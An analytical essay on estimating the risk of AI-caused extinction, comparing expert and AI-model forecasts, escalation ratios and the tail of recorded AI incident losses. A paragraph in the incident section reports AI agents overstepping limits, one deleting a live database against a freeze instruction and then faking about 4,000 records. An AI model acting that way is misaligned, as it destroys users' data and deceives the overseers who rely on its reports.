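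No one could score a forecast of extinction after the event, so forecasters lack the usual reward for being right. If extinction happened, a forecaster who had given it a 90% chance would get no credit, and one who had given it zero would face no penalty. As long as humanity survives, the lower forecast looks better. Betting has the same defect, because only people who bet on survival can ever collect. Forecasts of disempowerment have a milder version of the problem, because people might live to see it but could never confirm that it was permanent. Forecasters can therefore learn from their mistakes about disasters with 50 deaths, but not from mistakes about the most severe outcomes, for which they also have the least evidence.

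Some organisers deal with this by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It worked about as well as ordinary scoring on questions about Covid-19 policy. For AI extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor fear that forecasters will stay close to the medians from an earlier tournament because they expect others to, which would narrow the range of forecasts without any new evidence.

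Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to go high, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens. That argument works for rare events that leave survivors, but not for extinction, since nobody would be left to apply the penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons for underestimating the risk, arguing that people who use high estimates to justify restrictions have to defend those estimates. Their list of biases therefore can't show that the estimates are too high overall.

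### The dispute of autumn 2026

These arguments reached a much larger public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views. It explained that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear something like an aircraft maker's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster.

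The figure changed as it spread. *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (Irish Times, 2026) and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) both gave the deadline as 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four and makes the yearly risk roughly two and a half times as high. Reports also set the figure beside estimates for other outcomes, such as the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given of things going "really, really badly". This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which their audience then turns back into vague fears.

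Shendruk calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has himself given 10–20%, but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the Irish Times that forecasts are guesses, and she has written that they vary so much because "we are clueless". Yet she also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* rejects the probabilities without dismissing the danger.

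Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to the focus on extinction. It argues that a nuclear war AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if some people survived, and recommends studying plausible catastrophes and how they could happen. A government that took this advice could skip the last and weakest step of the inference, from catastrophe to extinction. It would still need a separate way to detect disempowerment.

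### Deciding without a trusted number

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and their main policy aims in *AI as Normal Technology* are reducing uncertainty and building resilience. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the original essay, replied that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make things worse, and that governments should also look for policies that help if the risk turns out to be high.

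Critics add that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid a judgement about how likely extinction is. In an invented example, a restriction would cost $100 billion and cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. If a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, the restriction pays for itself once the chance exceeds 1 in 8,000. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the restriction is acting as though the chance is lower. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and contested expert probabilities, as they did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

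In the same example, a range of forecasts from 0.1% to 10% is good enough, because every forecast passes the threshold and the government need not choose between them. If the range runs from one in a million to 10%, the forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the forecasts can't settle the matter. They also warn that people who count all future generations can make the loss so large that almost any probability justifies almost any measure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works only if the claimed probabilities deserve some trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

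Stating risks as numbers also exposes contradictions that words like "negligible" and "worrying" would hide. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, imagines a sceptic who gives AI a one in a million chance of causing an existential disaster. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the first figure to one in a thousand if it happened. Those three numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand risk afterwards is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. If the first two figures are right, the attack could raise the risk to one in 10,000 at most.

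In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts also state how strong the evidence is on each side. He imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. Someone might put the chance of a star at 1/3, based on the visible faces. The evidence guarantees only 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief, and allows as much as 4/6, which he calls Plausibility, and the gap between the two is ignorance. In one study, a sceptical group gave a 0.1% chance of AI extinction and a worried group gave 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have seen the same small amount of evidence for extinction and disagreed because they saw different amounts of evidence against it.

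An honest range of this kind for an escalation probability might run from almost zero to almost one, because almost nothing is known about it. That would be less misleading than a single figure, but a government could do little with it. The method's results also vary widely when it is used to combine opinions. If two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe, their combined Belief can be anything from 3% to 32%, depending on the rule and on whether the rest of each expert's confidence counts as ignorance or as evidence of safety. Lohn acknowledges that such results are a serious shortcoming.

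A more practical reply is to test forecasts where testing is possible. In a Financial Times column of 23 September 2026, the economist Tim Harford noted that the standard way to judge a forecast, to "set a deadline and wait", doesn't suit human extinction. He saw more promise in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, for which AI models forecast losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds to a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller losses, he wrote, and these "might well tell us something about larger risks". The models give AI less than a 5% chance of killing about a billion people by 2050, which conflicts sharply with Hubinger's figure. Harford doubts, however, that trading such percentages is a good way to start serious conversations about AI.

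Ord and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for any model that also predicts smaller, more common disasters. The nuclear engineers' safety assessments failed this test when Sornette's team compared them with recorded losses. If a model of AI risk failed in the same way, its estimates of extinction risk would not be credible. Passing the test would be much weaker evidence for those estimates if total loss is a different kind of event from smaller disasters.

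## What forecasters' own numbers say about how harm scales

Forecasters seldom state an escalation probability, but readers can calculate one by dividing the probability of a larger harm by that of a smaller harm it includes, if the same group forecast both. The newest surveys don't cover harms beyond the death of a tenth of humanity, so the figures for the step from there to extinction are several years old.

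### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought such an event was as likely as not to happen by 2035, if it happened at all.

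The panel also estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, commonly defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Dividing the 2% by the 62% gives an escalation probability of about 3%.

The experts' figures of 62% for the smaller events and 2% for a catastrophe by 2050 imply an escalation probability of about 3%, which is high for two levels that are a factor of 16 million apart in deaths. Under a power law with an exponent of 1.35, the lowest published for wars, only about 0.3% of the smaller events would grow that much, and the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would be 0.19%. Getting from 62% to 2% takes an exponent of about 1.21, which means a heavier tail for AI than any of the published fits imply for wars. The true gap is probably wider, because the 62% also covers events such as a cyberattack that costs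 $100 billion and kills nobody. If only half of the 62% came from events with 50 deaths, the escalation probability would be over 6%.

The experts' two answers don't show that they had a heavy-tailed curve in mind. They could have given the same answers if they expected two separate clusters of harm: many small accidents, and a 2% chance that a powerful system kills nearly everyone.

The causes that forecasters named suggest that the smaller and larger harms might be different events. For the smaller harm, they most often expected cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Few people think that an infrastructure error, such as one that disables a power grid, would kill 800 million people.

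### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. At launch it used GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which the institute chose for their scores on an index of general capability. Each week, every model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, and the institute publishes the median of the four forecasts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

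The next table compares AIRO's first forecasts of an AI catastrophe with those of the human experts, who also gave forecasts assuming slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid case, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
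| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' figures are close to what the experts expect if progress is rapid. For 2050, they ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median of the four was 6%, the other two forecasts must both have been at least 4.5%. Only Opus 5's forecast was below the human experts' 2%.

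Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%, rather than 6%. A weekly update may explain the difference. If so, the estimate fell by at least a sixth within weeks of the launch, which is a reason not to put much weight on the exact figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute's main evidence for trusting the models comes from ForecastBench, its benchmark of forecasting skill, on which an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026. The institute claims only that this gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available. ForecastBench can score only forecasts whose outcomes become known, and nobody will know for decades whether 12.3% by 2100 was a good forecast.

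AIRO could still be very useful for studying escalation, because the same models forecast many levels of harm, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds upwards. Human forecasters would tire of so many questions. With a full set of answers, a reader could check that the probabilities never rise with severity and see whether the curve bends. But the highest death toll in the institute's announcement is a tenth of humanity. Beyond that, the models forecast disempowerment rather than deaths, so AIRO's published levels do not cover the step from catastrophe to extinction.

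In a separate study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) did ask AI models about total loss. Kauk asked 241 models, five times each at every setting and without web access, for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. Their median was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

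Kauk's 10% for total loss and AIRO's 12.3% for a catastrophe come from different questions and different sets of models. Kauk's question had no deadline, and it included disempowerment, which can happen without a catastrophe. The two figures therefore don't show that four in five catastrophes would end in total loss.

Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo published polls and other human writing rather than being independent judgements. In their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. A typical model's estimate rose with price, which Kauk used as a rough proxy for capability, from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. That could mean that more capable models assess the danger more accurately, or only that they have learned from more of what worried people have written. Either way, AIRO's agreement with human forecasters would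 be weak confirmation of the human forecasts, because its models can look up the LEAP results before they answer.

Kauk also asked the models what would most likely cause the total loss. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, organisational failures (which include accidents) in 1%, and malicious use in almost none. LEAP's forecasters gave quite different causes for an event with 50 deaths. If both sets of answers are roughly right, most small disasters are not early stages of a total loss, so multiplying upwards from them would be a mistake.

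### Surveys of a million deaths

Two other groups have forecast harm at around a million deaths, a level between LEAP's two. Saeri and colleagues surveyed the larger group, 272 experts, in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their ratings after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity for the following five years. Assuming organisations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level. AI with dangerous capabilities came highest, at 21.5%.

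The top level is too wide for these figures to show how harm escalates within it. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* reproduces the scale, on which the top level begins at a million deaths and also includes an existential threat to humanity. An expert who expected a cyberattack costing $100 billion would have chosen the same level as one who expected extinction, and an expert who feared the worldwide collapse of democracy might have chosen it too. The 21.5% is therefore consistent with any extinction risk from zero to 21.5%.

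Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms grouped at each level may not be equally severe. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. The financial scale also has a gap, because the second-highest level ends at $10 billion and the highest begins at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of expert beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies.

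Readers also cannot combine the 24 figures into a total, because the risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of reaching the top level, the chance that at least one did so would be 85%. At the other extreme, all 24 figures could describe much the same few disasters, and the total would be near 21.5%. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers themselves warned against adding the risks together.

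Samotsvety's October 2024 estimate of 10% for AI uses a much clearer threshold of more than a million deaths in a single year. The group's aggregate estimates were far lower for biological weapons, at 2.2%, and for biological or chemical accidents, at 2.6%. Its forecasters' estimates for biological weapons ranged only from 2% to 2.5%, and they disagreed much more about AI.

Samotsvety presents these events as potential precursors of existential risk, which suggests disasters that happen before an existential catastrophe and leave people time to respond. But one forecaster commented, "Superintelligence soon and quite dangerous". A forecaster with that view was probably including extinction itself in the forecast of a million deaths. The 10% would then cover both precursors and total losses, and a reader who multiplied it by the chance that a *precursor* leads to extinction would underestimate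 the chance of extinction. The comments also show uncertainty about whether to count a war caused by AI under AI or under war.

### Older surveys that reach extinction

Only older work shows what forecasters think would happen after AI had killed a tenth of humanity or a billion people. In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks gave their best guesses of the chances of several kinds of disaster before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports median chances of 10% that superintelligent AI would kill at least a million people, 5% that it would kill at least a billion, and 5% that it would cause extinction. Because the last two medians are equal, they imply that if AI killed a billion people, it would certainly kill everyone.

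The same participants thought other disasters that killed a billion people were less likely than AI to end in extinction. For nuclear war they gave 30%, 10% and 1%, which implies that a war that killed a billion people would have a 10% chance of ending in extinction. The equivalent figure was 20% for engineered pandemics and 1% for natural ones. Molecular nanotechnology, then a popular worry, came closest to AI, at 50%.

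The Forecasting Research Institute later put similar questions to a more carefully chosen group, the 169 superforecasters and specialists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI, while the median AI expert gave 12% and 3%.

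Metaculus directly asks forecasters how likely a catastrophe is to escalate to near extinction. Its Ragnarök series asks whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100, whether AI would be the main cause if one did, and whether the population would then fall by at least 95%. In 2023, the series gave a 6.16% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 3.39% chance of near extinction by AI. The second figure matches 55% of the first to two decimal places, so it appears to come from multiplying the answers in the series rather than from a separate forecast. For nuclear war, the corresponding ratio was about 2%.

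The levels in these surveys are unevenly spaced, so the last column of the next table rescales each ratio to a tenfold rise in deaths, assuming a power law between the two levels. Every row except the first uses historical data.

| Forecasters | Smaller harm | Larger harm | Escalation probability | Per tenfold rise in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 (by 2050) | 50 deaths or $100 billion: 62% | A tenth of humanity: 2% | 3% | 62% |
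| History: Metaculus, 2023 | A tenth of humanity: 6.16% | Near extinction: 3.39% | 55% | 54% |
| History: tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity: 2.13% | Extinction: 0.38% | 18% | 18% |
| History: tournament, AI experts, 2022 | A tenth of humanity: 12% | Extinction: 3% | 25% | 25% |
| History: Oxford, 2008 | A million deaths: 10% | A billion deaths: 5% | 50% | 79% |
| History: Oxford, 2008 | A billion deaths: 5% | Extinction: 5% | 100% | 100% |

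The average published exponent for wars, 1.60, implies that 25% of wars that reach a given death toll go on to reach ten times that toll. The tournament's AI experts gave a similar chance that an AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill everyone, and the superforecasters put it slightly below 25%. Neither result fits the two-cluster view, on which nearly every such disaster would kill everyone. The Oxford figures fit that view perfectly, and the Metaculus figures fall in between.

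In the tournament, the experts' figure for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap comes from the chance of a catastrophe, where the two groups differed by a factor of 5.6. They differed by a factor of only 1.4 on the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. But the superforecasters put the chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to disempowerment at 5%, far below Carlsmith's 40%. People may find it easier to agree about the last tenfold increase in deaths than about the earlier increases in harm.

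Applying the old ratios of 18% to 55% to LEAP's new forecast of 5% by 2100 gives a chance of extinction or near extinction between about 0.9% and 2.8%. AIRO's 12.3% gives between 2.2% and 6.8%. These estimates assume that the 2026 forecasters share the views of different people from three or four years earlier. The tournament's AI experts and LEAP's already differ on the smaller harm, giving it a 12% and a 5% chance by 2100 respectively. Critics of the tournament suspected that it had recruited too many experts who were already worried about AI.

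### Why AI's ratios may be too high

Forecasters may be right that AI disasters are harder to stop than nuclear wars, since an AI system that could kill a billion people might have the means and motive to kill everyone else. But some of the difference could come from how the surveys defined the smaller harm.

The Oxford question covered only deaths from *superintelligent* AI, which left out almost every modest accident. Even the smaller harm therefore had to come from the kind of system that people think could cause extinction. The questions about war were far broader, and participants gave a 98% chance that wars of all kinds would kill a million people by 2100. A question limited to wars between states with thousands of nuclear warheads would have produced a higher ratio than the one for all wars, because it too would have left out most of the smaller events.

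Missing answers can raise a ratio too. Sandberg and Bostrom left blanks out of their results and admit that some might have meant zero. Suppose ten people give a 4% chance of a billion deaths. Five of them also give 4% for extinction, and the other five leave that question blank because they think extinction is impossible. With the blanks left out, the average for extinction is 4% and the ratio is 100%. Counting the blanks as zeros lowers the average to 2% and the ratio to 50%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, leaves zeros out of its averages. Zeros are probably more common for extinction than for smaller harms, so leaving them out would tend to make escalation look more likely.

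A further weakness of Metaculus forecasts is that different users answer each question. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* warned a reader against comparing the forecasts closely for this reason, saying the results can be fairly inconsistent. Few people may answer the third in a series of linked questions, and those who do may be unusually interested in extinction.

Metaculus forecasts on the direct question about AI have also moved a great deal. Copies saved at different times put the chance that an AI catastrophe leads to near extinction at 22%, 30%, 57% and 68% (ordered by size, not date). If the chance of the catastrophe stayed at 6.16%, the chance of near extinction would range from 1.4% to 4.2%. At 22%, the Metaculus estimate would match the tournament's, and at 68% it would be closer to Oxford's.

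### A ratio of medians is not a median ratio

Most of the ratios in the table divide one median by another, and the two medians may belong to different people. Consider three invented forecasters:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own escalation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2% | 1.8% | 90% |
| Ben | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| Clara | 40% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 1.8% | 90% |

Dividing the medians gives 18%, the same as the superforecasters' ratio in 2022, but nobody in this group believes a figure close to that. Anna and Ben think a catastrophe would almost certainly lead to human extinction, and Clara thinks it almost certainly would not. The tournament's 18% might be the result of a similar split, or it might be close to what most superforecasters thought.

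The median of the forecasters' own ratios, 90%, describes the group better, but it isn't obviously the right number to use either. Suppose a reader trusts Anna, Ben and Clara equally and a catastrophe then happens. Clara had given it 20 times the probability that Anna had, so the reader should now trust Clara more. The reader can allow for this by dividing the mean chance of extinction by the mean chance of catastrophe, which gives 3.7% over 17.3%, or about 22%. This is much lower than 90% because the forecaster who gave catastrophe the highest probability also thought it would be survivable.

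In the LEAP survey, the institute calculated a different ratio for each respondent separately: the share of their total catastrophic risk that came from AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median share among experts was 67%. Dividing the median forecasts for 2100, 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe of any kind, gives the same figure, so dividing medians sometimes works. Calculating the ratio of the 2% to the 62% for each respondent would show whether experts think that about 3% of the smaller events grow into catastrophes.

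### From 95% to everyone

Metaculus's last level is near extinction, which leaves up to 400 million people alive. To get from there to extinction, Grilo treats the forecasts at 10% and 95% as two points on a power law. He draws the straight line through them on logarithmic axes and reads off its value at 100%. If P₁₀ and P₉₅ are the two forecasts, the line gives

a − 1 = ln(P₁₀/P₉₅) / ln(0.95/0.10)

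and

P(extinction) = P₉₅ × 0.95^(a−1).

With the 2023 figures for AI, 6.16% and 3.39%, a − 1 is about 0.27. The probability of extinction is then 3.34%, almost the same as that of near extinction, so if AI killed 95% of people, there would be a 99% chance that it killed the rest. The method is simple and uses forecasts people have made about AI, so it doesn't need a slope taken from wars.

But the forecasts barely affect the last stretch of the line. For nuclear war, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 2% chance that a catastrophe would become near extinction. The line through those points is far steeper, but it still implies a 91% chance that the last 5% of humanity would die if the other 95% did. This is because going from 95% dead to 100% dead multiplies the death toll by only 1.05, and no plausible power law falls much over so short a distance.

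Extrapolating from the number of survivors instead of deaths gives much lower chances of extinction. Going from 10% dead to 95% dead divides the number of survivors by 18. Going from 95% dead to about 8,000 survivors, perhaps too few and too scattered to recover, divides it by another 50,000. If the chance of reaching each level fell with the number of survivors at the rate the two AI forecasts imply, the chance of extinction would be about 0.36%, roughly a ninth of the figure from the line through deaths. For nuclear war, switching from deaths to survivors would lower the chance that near extinction becomes extinction from 91% to about 1 in 2 million.

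Nothing in the forecasts favours one scale over the other. Counting deaths may be better if an AI system hunts people down, since the last survivors would be no safer than the first victims. Counting survivors may be better if people die from hunger and disease, because isolated groups would be the hardest to reach. A forecaster who uses Grilo's line for AI is therefore already assuming something about how the disaster would unfold.

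### How the wording changes the answer

The wording of a question can matter more than any of these calculations. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% in one version of the survey, but in another it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The versions showed people different sample probabilities, and people answered with percentages in one and odds in the other, so either difference could be responsible.

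Members of the public have little practice with very small numbers. Experienced forecasters would probably be steadier, but they have difficulty too. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute's account of its plans after the tournament, describes two opposite errors. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it could not happen, but once someone asks them to think about it, as a survey about extinction does, they give it far too high a chance.

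Both errors affect escalation probabilities because extinction is normally the smaller of the two numbers. Someone who never gives a probability between 0% and 1%, and who puts catastrophe at 2%, can only imply an escalation probability of zero or at least 50%. If asked for odds, the same person could put extinction at 1 in 5,000, which implies an escalation probability of 1%. Rounding alone probably doesn't explain Oxford's 5% for both catastrophe and extinction, though, because the same participants gave a natural pandemic a 0.05% chance of causing extinction.

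The obvious precaution is to ask directly for the probability that a catastrophe becomes extinction, as Metaculus does, because the answer is usually large enough for people to think about. It would be better to ask for the separate probabilities of catastrophe and extinction as well. If someone gives 2% for catastrophe, 1% for extinction and 5% for the chance that a catastrophe becomes extinction, at least one answer must be wrong, because the first two imply a 50% chance. The interviewer can then ask which one to correct.

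### What a good record on small questions can show

The 2022 tournament included short-range questions so the organisers could check forecasters' accuracy within a few years. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. They covered subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall.

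The superforecasters and the AI experts were equally accurate over the three years checked. Readers therefore have less reason to prefer the superforecasters for their record or the AI experts for their knowledge of the subject. The AI experts' figure for extinction was eight times the superforecasters', so at least one of the figures must be badly wrong, but we can't tell which from the groups' accuracy about the near future.

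Good results on small questions still show that a forecaster follows the evidence, understands base rates and doesn't routinely exaggerate. Questions about AI benchmarks also test beliefs about the speed of progress, which matter for forecasts of larger harms. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. A forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated AI progress should therefore probably raise their forecast of catastrophe. In this way, a track record can improve an estimate of the smaller harm even if no disaster has happened.

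A forecaster's score on a question about moderate harm is much weaker evidence of how well they judge escalation. Two forecasters might both give a 20% chance that AI kills at least a thousand people by 2030, while one thinks that 1 in 1,000 such disasters would end in extinction and the other thinks 1 in 4. Their scores on that question will be identical whatever happens. If such a disaster occurs without causing extinction, that favours the first forecaster, but only by 4 to 3. Ten such disasters would raise the odds to nearly 18 to 1, provided that each had a real chance of causing extinction.

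## What recorded AI harm can show about larger harm

Forecasters could rely less on opinion if the record of AI harm showed how often harms of different sizes occur. Records of wars, reactor accidents and solar storms include the size and date of most events. The AI record lists many events but gives the size of only a few, and the measured losses from AI errors are mostly small.

### What the record contains

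The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 cases, includes an incident only if journalists cover it or a volunteer submits it. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) therefore treat its count as a minimum in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Their report is about how insurers could cover AI agents, which are systems that act with little or no human oversight.

Lawsuits also record AI harm. Trout and colleagues found 411 separate cases in a university database of AI litigation, of which 173 concerned generative or frontier AI and began between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a count of about 800 AI suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from the year before. The two counts probably use different definitions, but the gap shows how much the number of incidents depends on who is counting. Many suits settle out of court, so the public never learns what the harm cost.

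Insurers would normally use past claims, but AI agents have no claims history yet. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, therefore collected 31 public losses, mostly from cyberattacks and software failures, to check the scale of losses in their model. A few of them show the range:

| Event | Type | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot misstates a fare policy | AI error | $812 |
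| Lawyers file citations that an AI invented | AI error | $5,000 |
| Ransomware attack on Garmin | Cyberattack | about $10 million |
| Faulty trading software at Knight Capital | Software failure | $460 million |
| Delta's flight disruption after a faulty CrowdStrike update | Software failure | $500 million (the airline's disputed figure) |
| Attack on Change Healthcare | Cyberattack | $2.3 billion (the company's projection) |

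The two AI errors are the smallest of the 14 losses that Xu and colleagues describe individually, and the next smallest is 2,000 times the larger of the two. A curve fitted to all 31 losses would mostly describe hackers and bad software updates, and Xu and colleagues don't fit one. They use the losses to judge how severe an agent's failure could be, and assume its frequency. They also sorted 10,037 public cyber incidents by type of loss, and all but one matched a type in their model. That supports their list of types, but it doesn't show how often agents will cause any of them.

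AI agents have already acted without permission, and the harm in these cases is hard to measure in dollars. A coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a live database after an instruction to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records. In 2026 an agent destroyed the live database of another company, PocketOS, in nine seconds. Another agent gained read and write access to the database behind an AI platform used by more than 40,000 people at the consultancy McKinsey. If nobody misuses such access, the loss may be close to zero, and the case could rank below a chatbot's mistake about a refund. A list of losses therefore leaves out some of the best evidence about what agents could do.

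### How the record distorts a curve

Costly incidents are more likely to make the news, so a curve fitted to reported incidents is too flat. If an incident that costs ten times as much is twice as likely to enter the database, the fitted exponent will be about 0.3 too low. Extending the curve from $50 million to a trillion dollars, a factor of 20,000, would then overstate the chance of that escalation about 20-fold.

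Other gaps in the record have the opposite effect. When a company settles a large claim privately, that loss stays out of the record, which makes the curve too steep. Agents also often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results, and the people who lose money may never trace the loss to AI. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger.

AI also changes faster than large losses accumulate. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents involved in an incident two years ago could complete tasks only a 64th as long as today's agents can. A forecaster who pools several years of incidents fits one curve to several generations of technology, while one who uses only the latest year has very few large losses. Pooling would be safe if new technology changed the number of accidents but not the shape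 of the tail. That seems to have happened with nuclear power, but nobody has yet shown it for AI.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger worst cases

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market and employs the lead author of the Trout report, has tried to measure how AI incidents have grown relative to use. Its index of incidents combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish on abuse of their systems. Its index of use combines numbers of users and messages, volume of text processed, and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 incidents rose 3.8-fold and use rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

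The fall doesn't depend on any single measure. When the company left out one measure at a time, the fall ranged from 69% to 89%. When it left out two, the trend was still downward in 35 of 36 combinations, and incomplete data partly explain the exception. Trout and colleagues still say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The index combines banned accounts with lawsuits, and it doesn't measure what any incident cost.

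The fall is also less reassuring than it seems, because the number of incidents nearly quadrupled. If the distribution of losses per incident had stayed the same, the yearly chance of a very large loss would have nearly quadrupled too.

Trout and colleagues think the distribution of AI harm is getting worse. Their examples run from a 2022 incident involving Air Canada's chatbot to a 2025 lawsuit against Google, in which a solar company alleges that false statements by an AI search feature cost it tens of millions of dollars. They expect that some current wrongful-death suits could each settle for millions or tens of millions. They also cite experiments in which AI's capabilities improved faster than its reliability.

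These cases are examples, though, not a systematic record of losses. Air Canada's is famous but may not have been the costliest of its year, and no court had confirmed the loss the solar company claimed. The largest loss also tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if AI becomes no more dangerous. Under a power law with an exponent of 2, four times as many incidents produce a largest loss about four times as big. Showing that the tail is thickening would require comparing the costs of all known incidents from different years.

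### Two curves through the same thousand incidents

Even a perfect record might not settle the tail. Suppose a database holds 1,000 AI incidents that each cost at least $50,000, and the largest cost $50 million. A power law with an exponent of 2 fits them well, so each tenfold rise in cost divides the number of incidents by ten. A second curve is the same power law multiplied by a factor that fades as losses grow:

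Power law: P(X ≥ x) = m/x

Thinner curve: P(X ≥ x) = (m/x) · e^(−x/c)

Here X is the cost of an incident, m is $50,000 and c, which sets where the curve bends, is $100 billion.

| Cost of at least | Expected among 1,000 incidents, power law | Expected among 1,000 incidents, thinner curve |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 100 | 100 |
| $5 million | 10 | 10 |
| $50 million | 1 | 1 |
| $100 billion | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
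| $1 trillion | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

At $50 million the curves differ by one part in 2,000, which no statistical test could detect in a record of this size. At a trillion dollars, the level in Carlsmith's fourth premise, they differ by a factor of 22,000. Under the power law, each incident has a 1 in 20 million chance of costing that much, compared with about 1 in 440 billion under the thinner curve.

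A thousand incidents are enough to estimate the exponent to within about 0.06 with 95% confidence. An error of that size changes the power law's trillion-dollar figure by a factor of about three. The choice of curve affects the figure thousands of times more, and further incidents of ordinary size won't show which curve is right, because the curves separate clearly only near $100 billion. Even under the power law, only one incident in 2 million is that costly.

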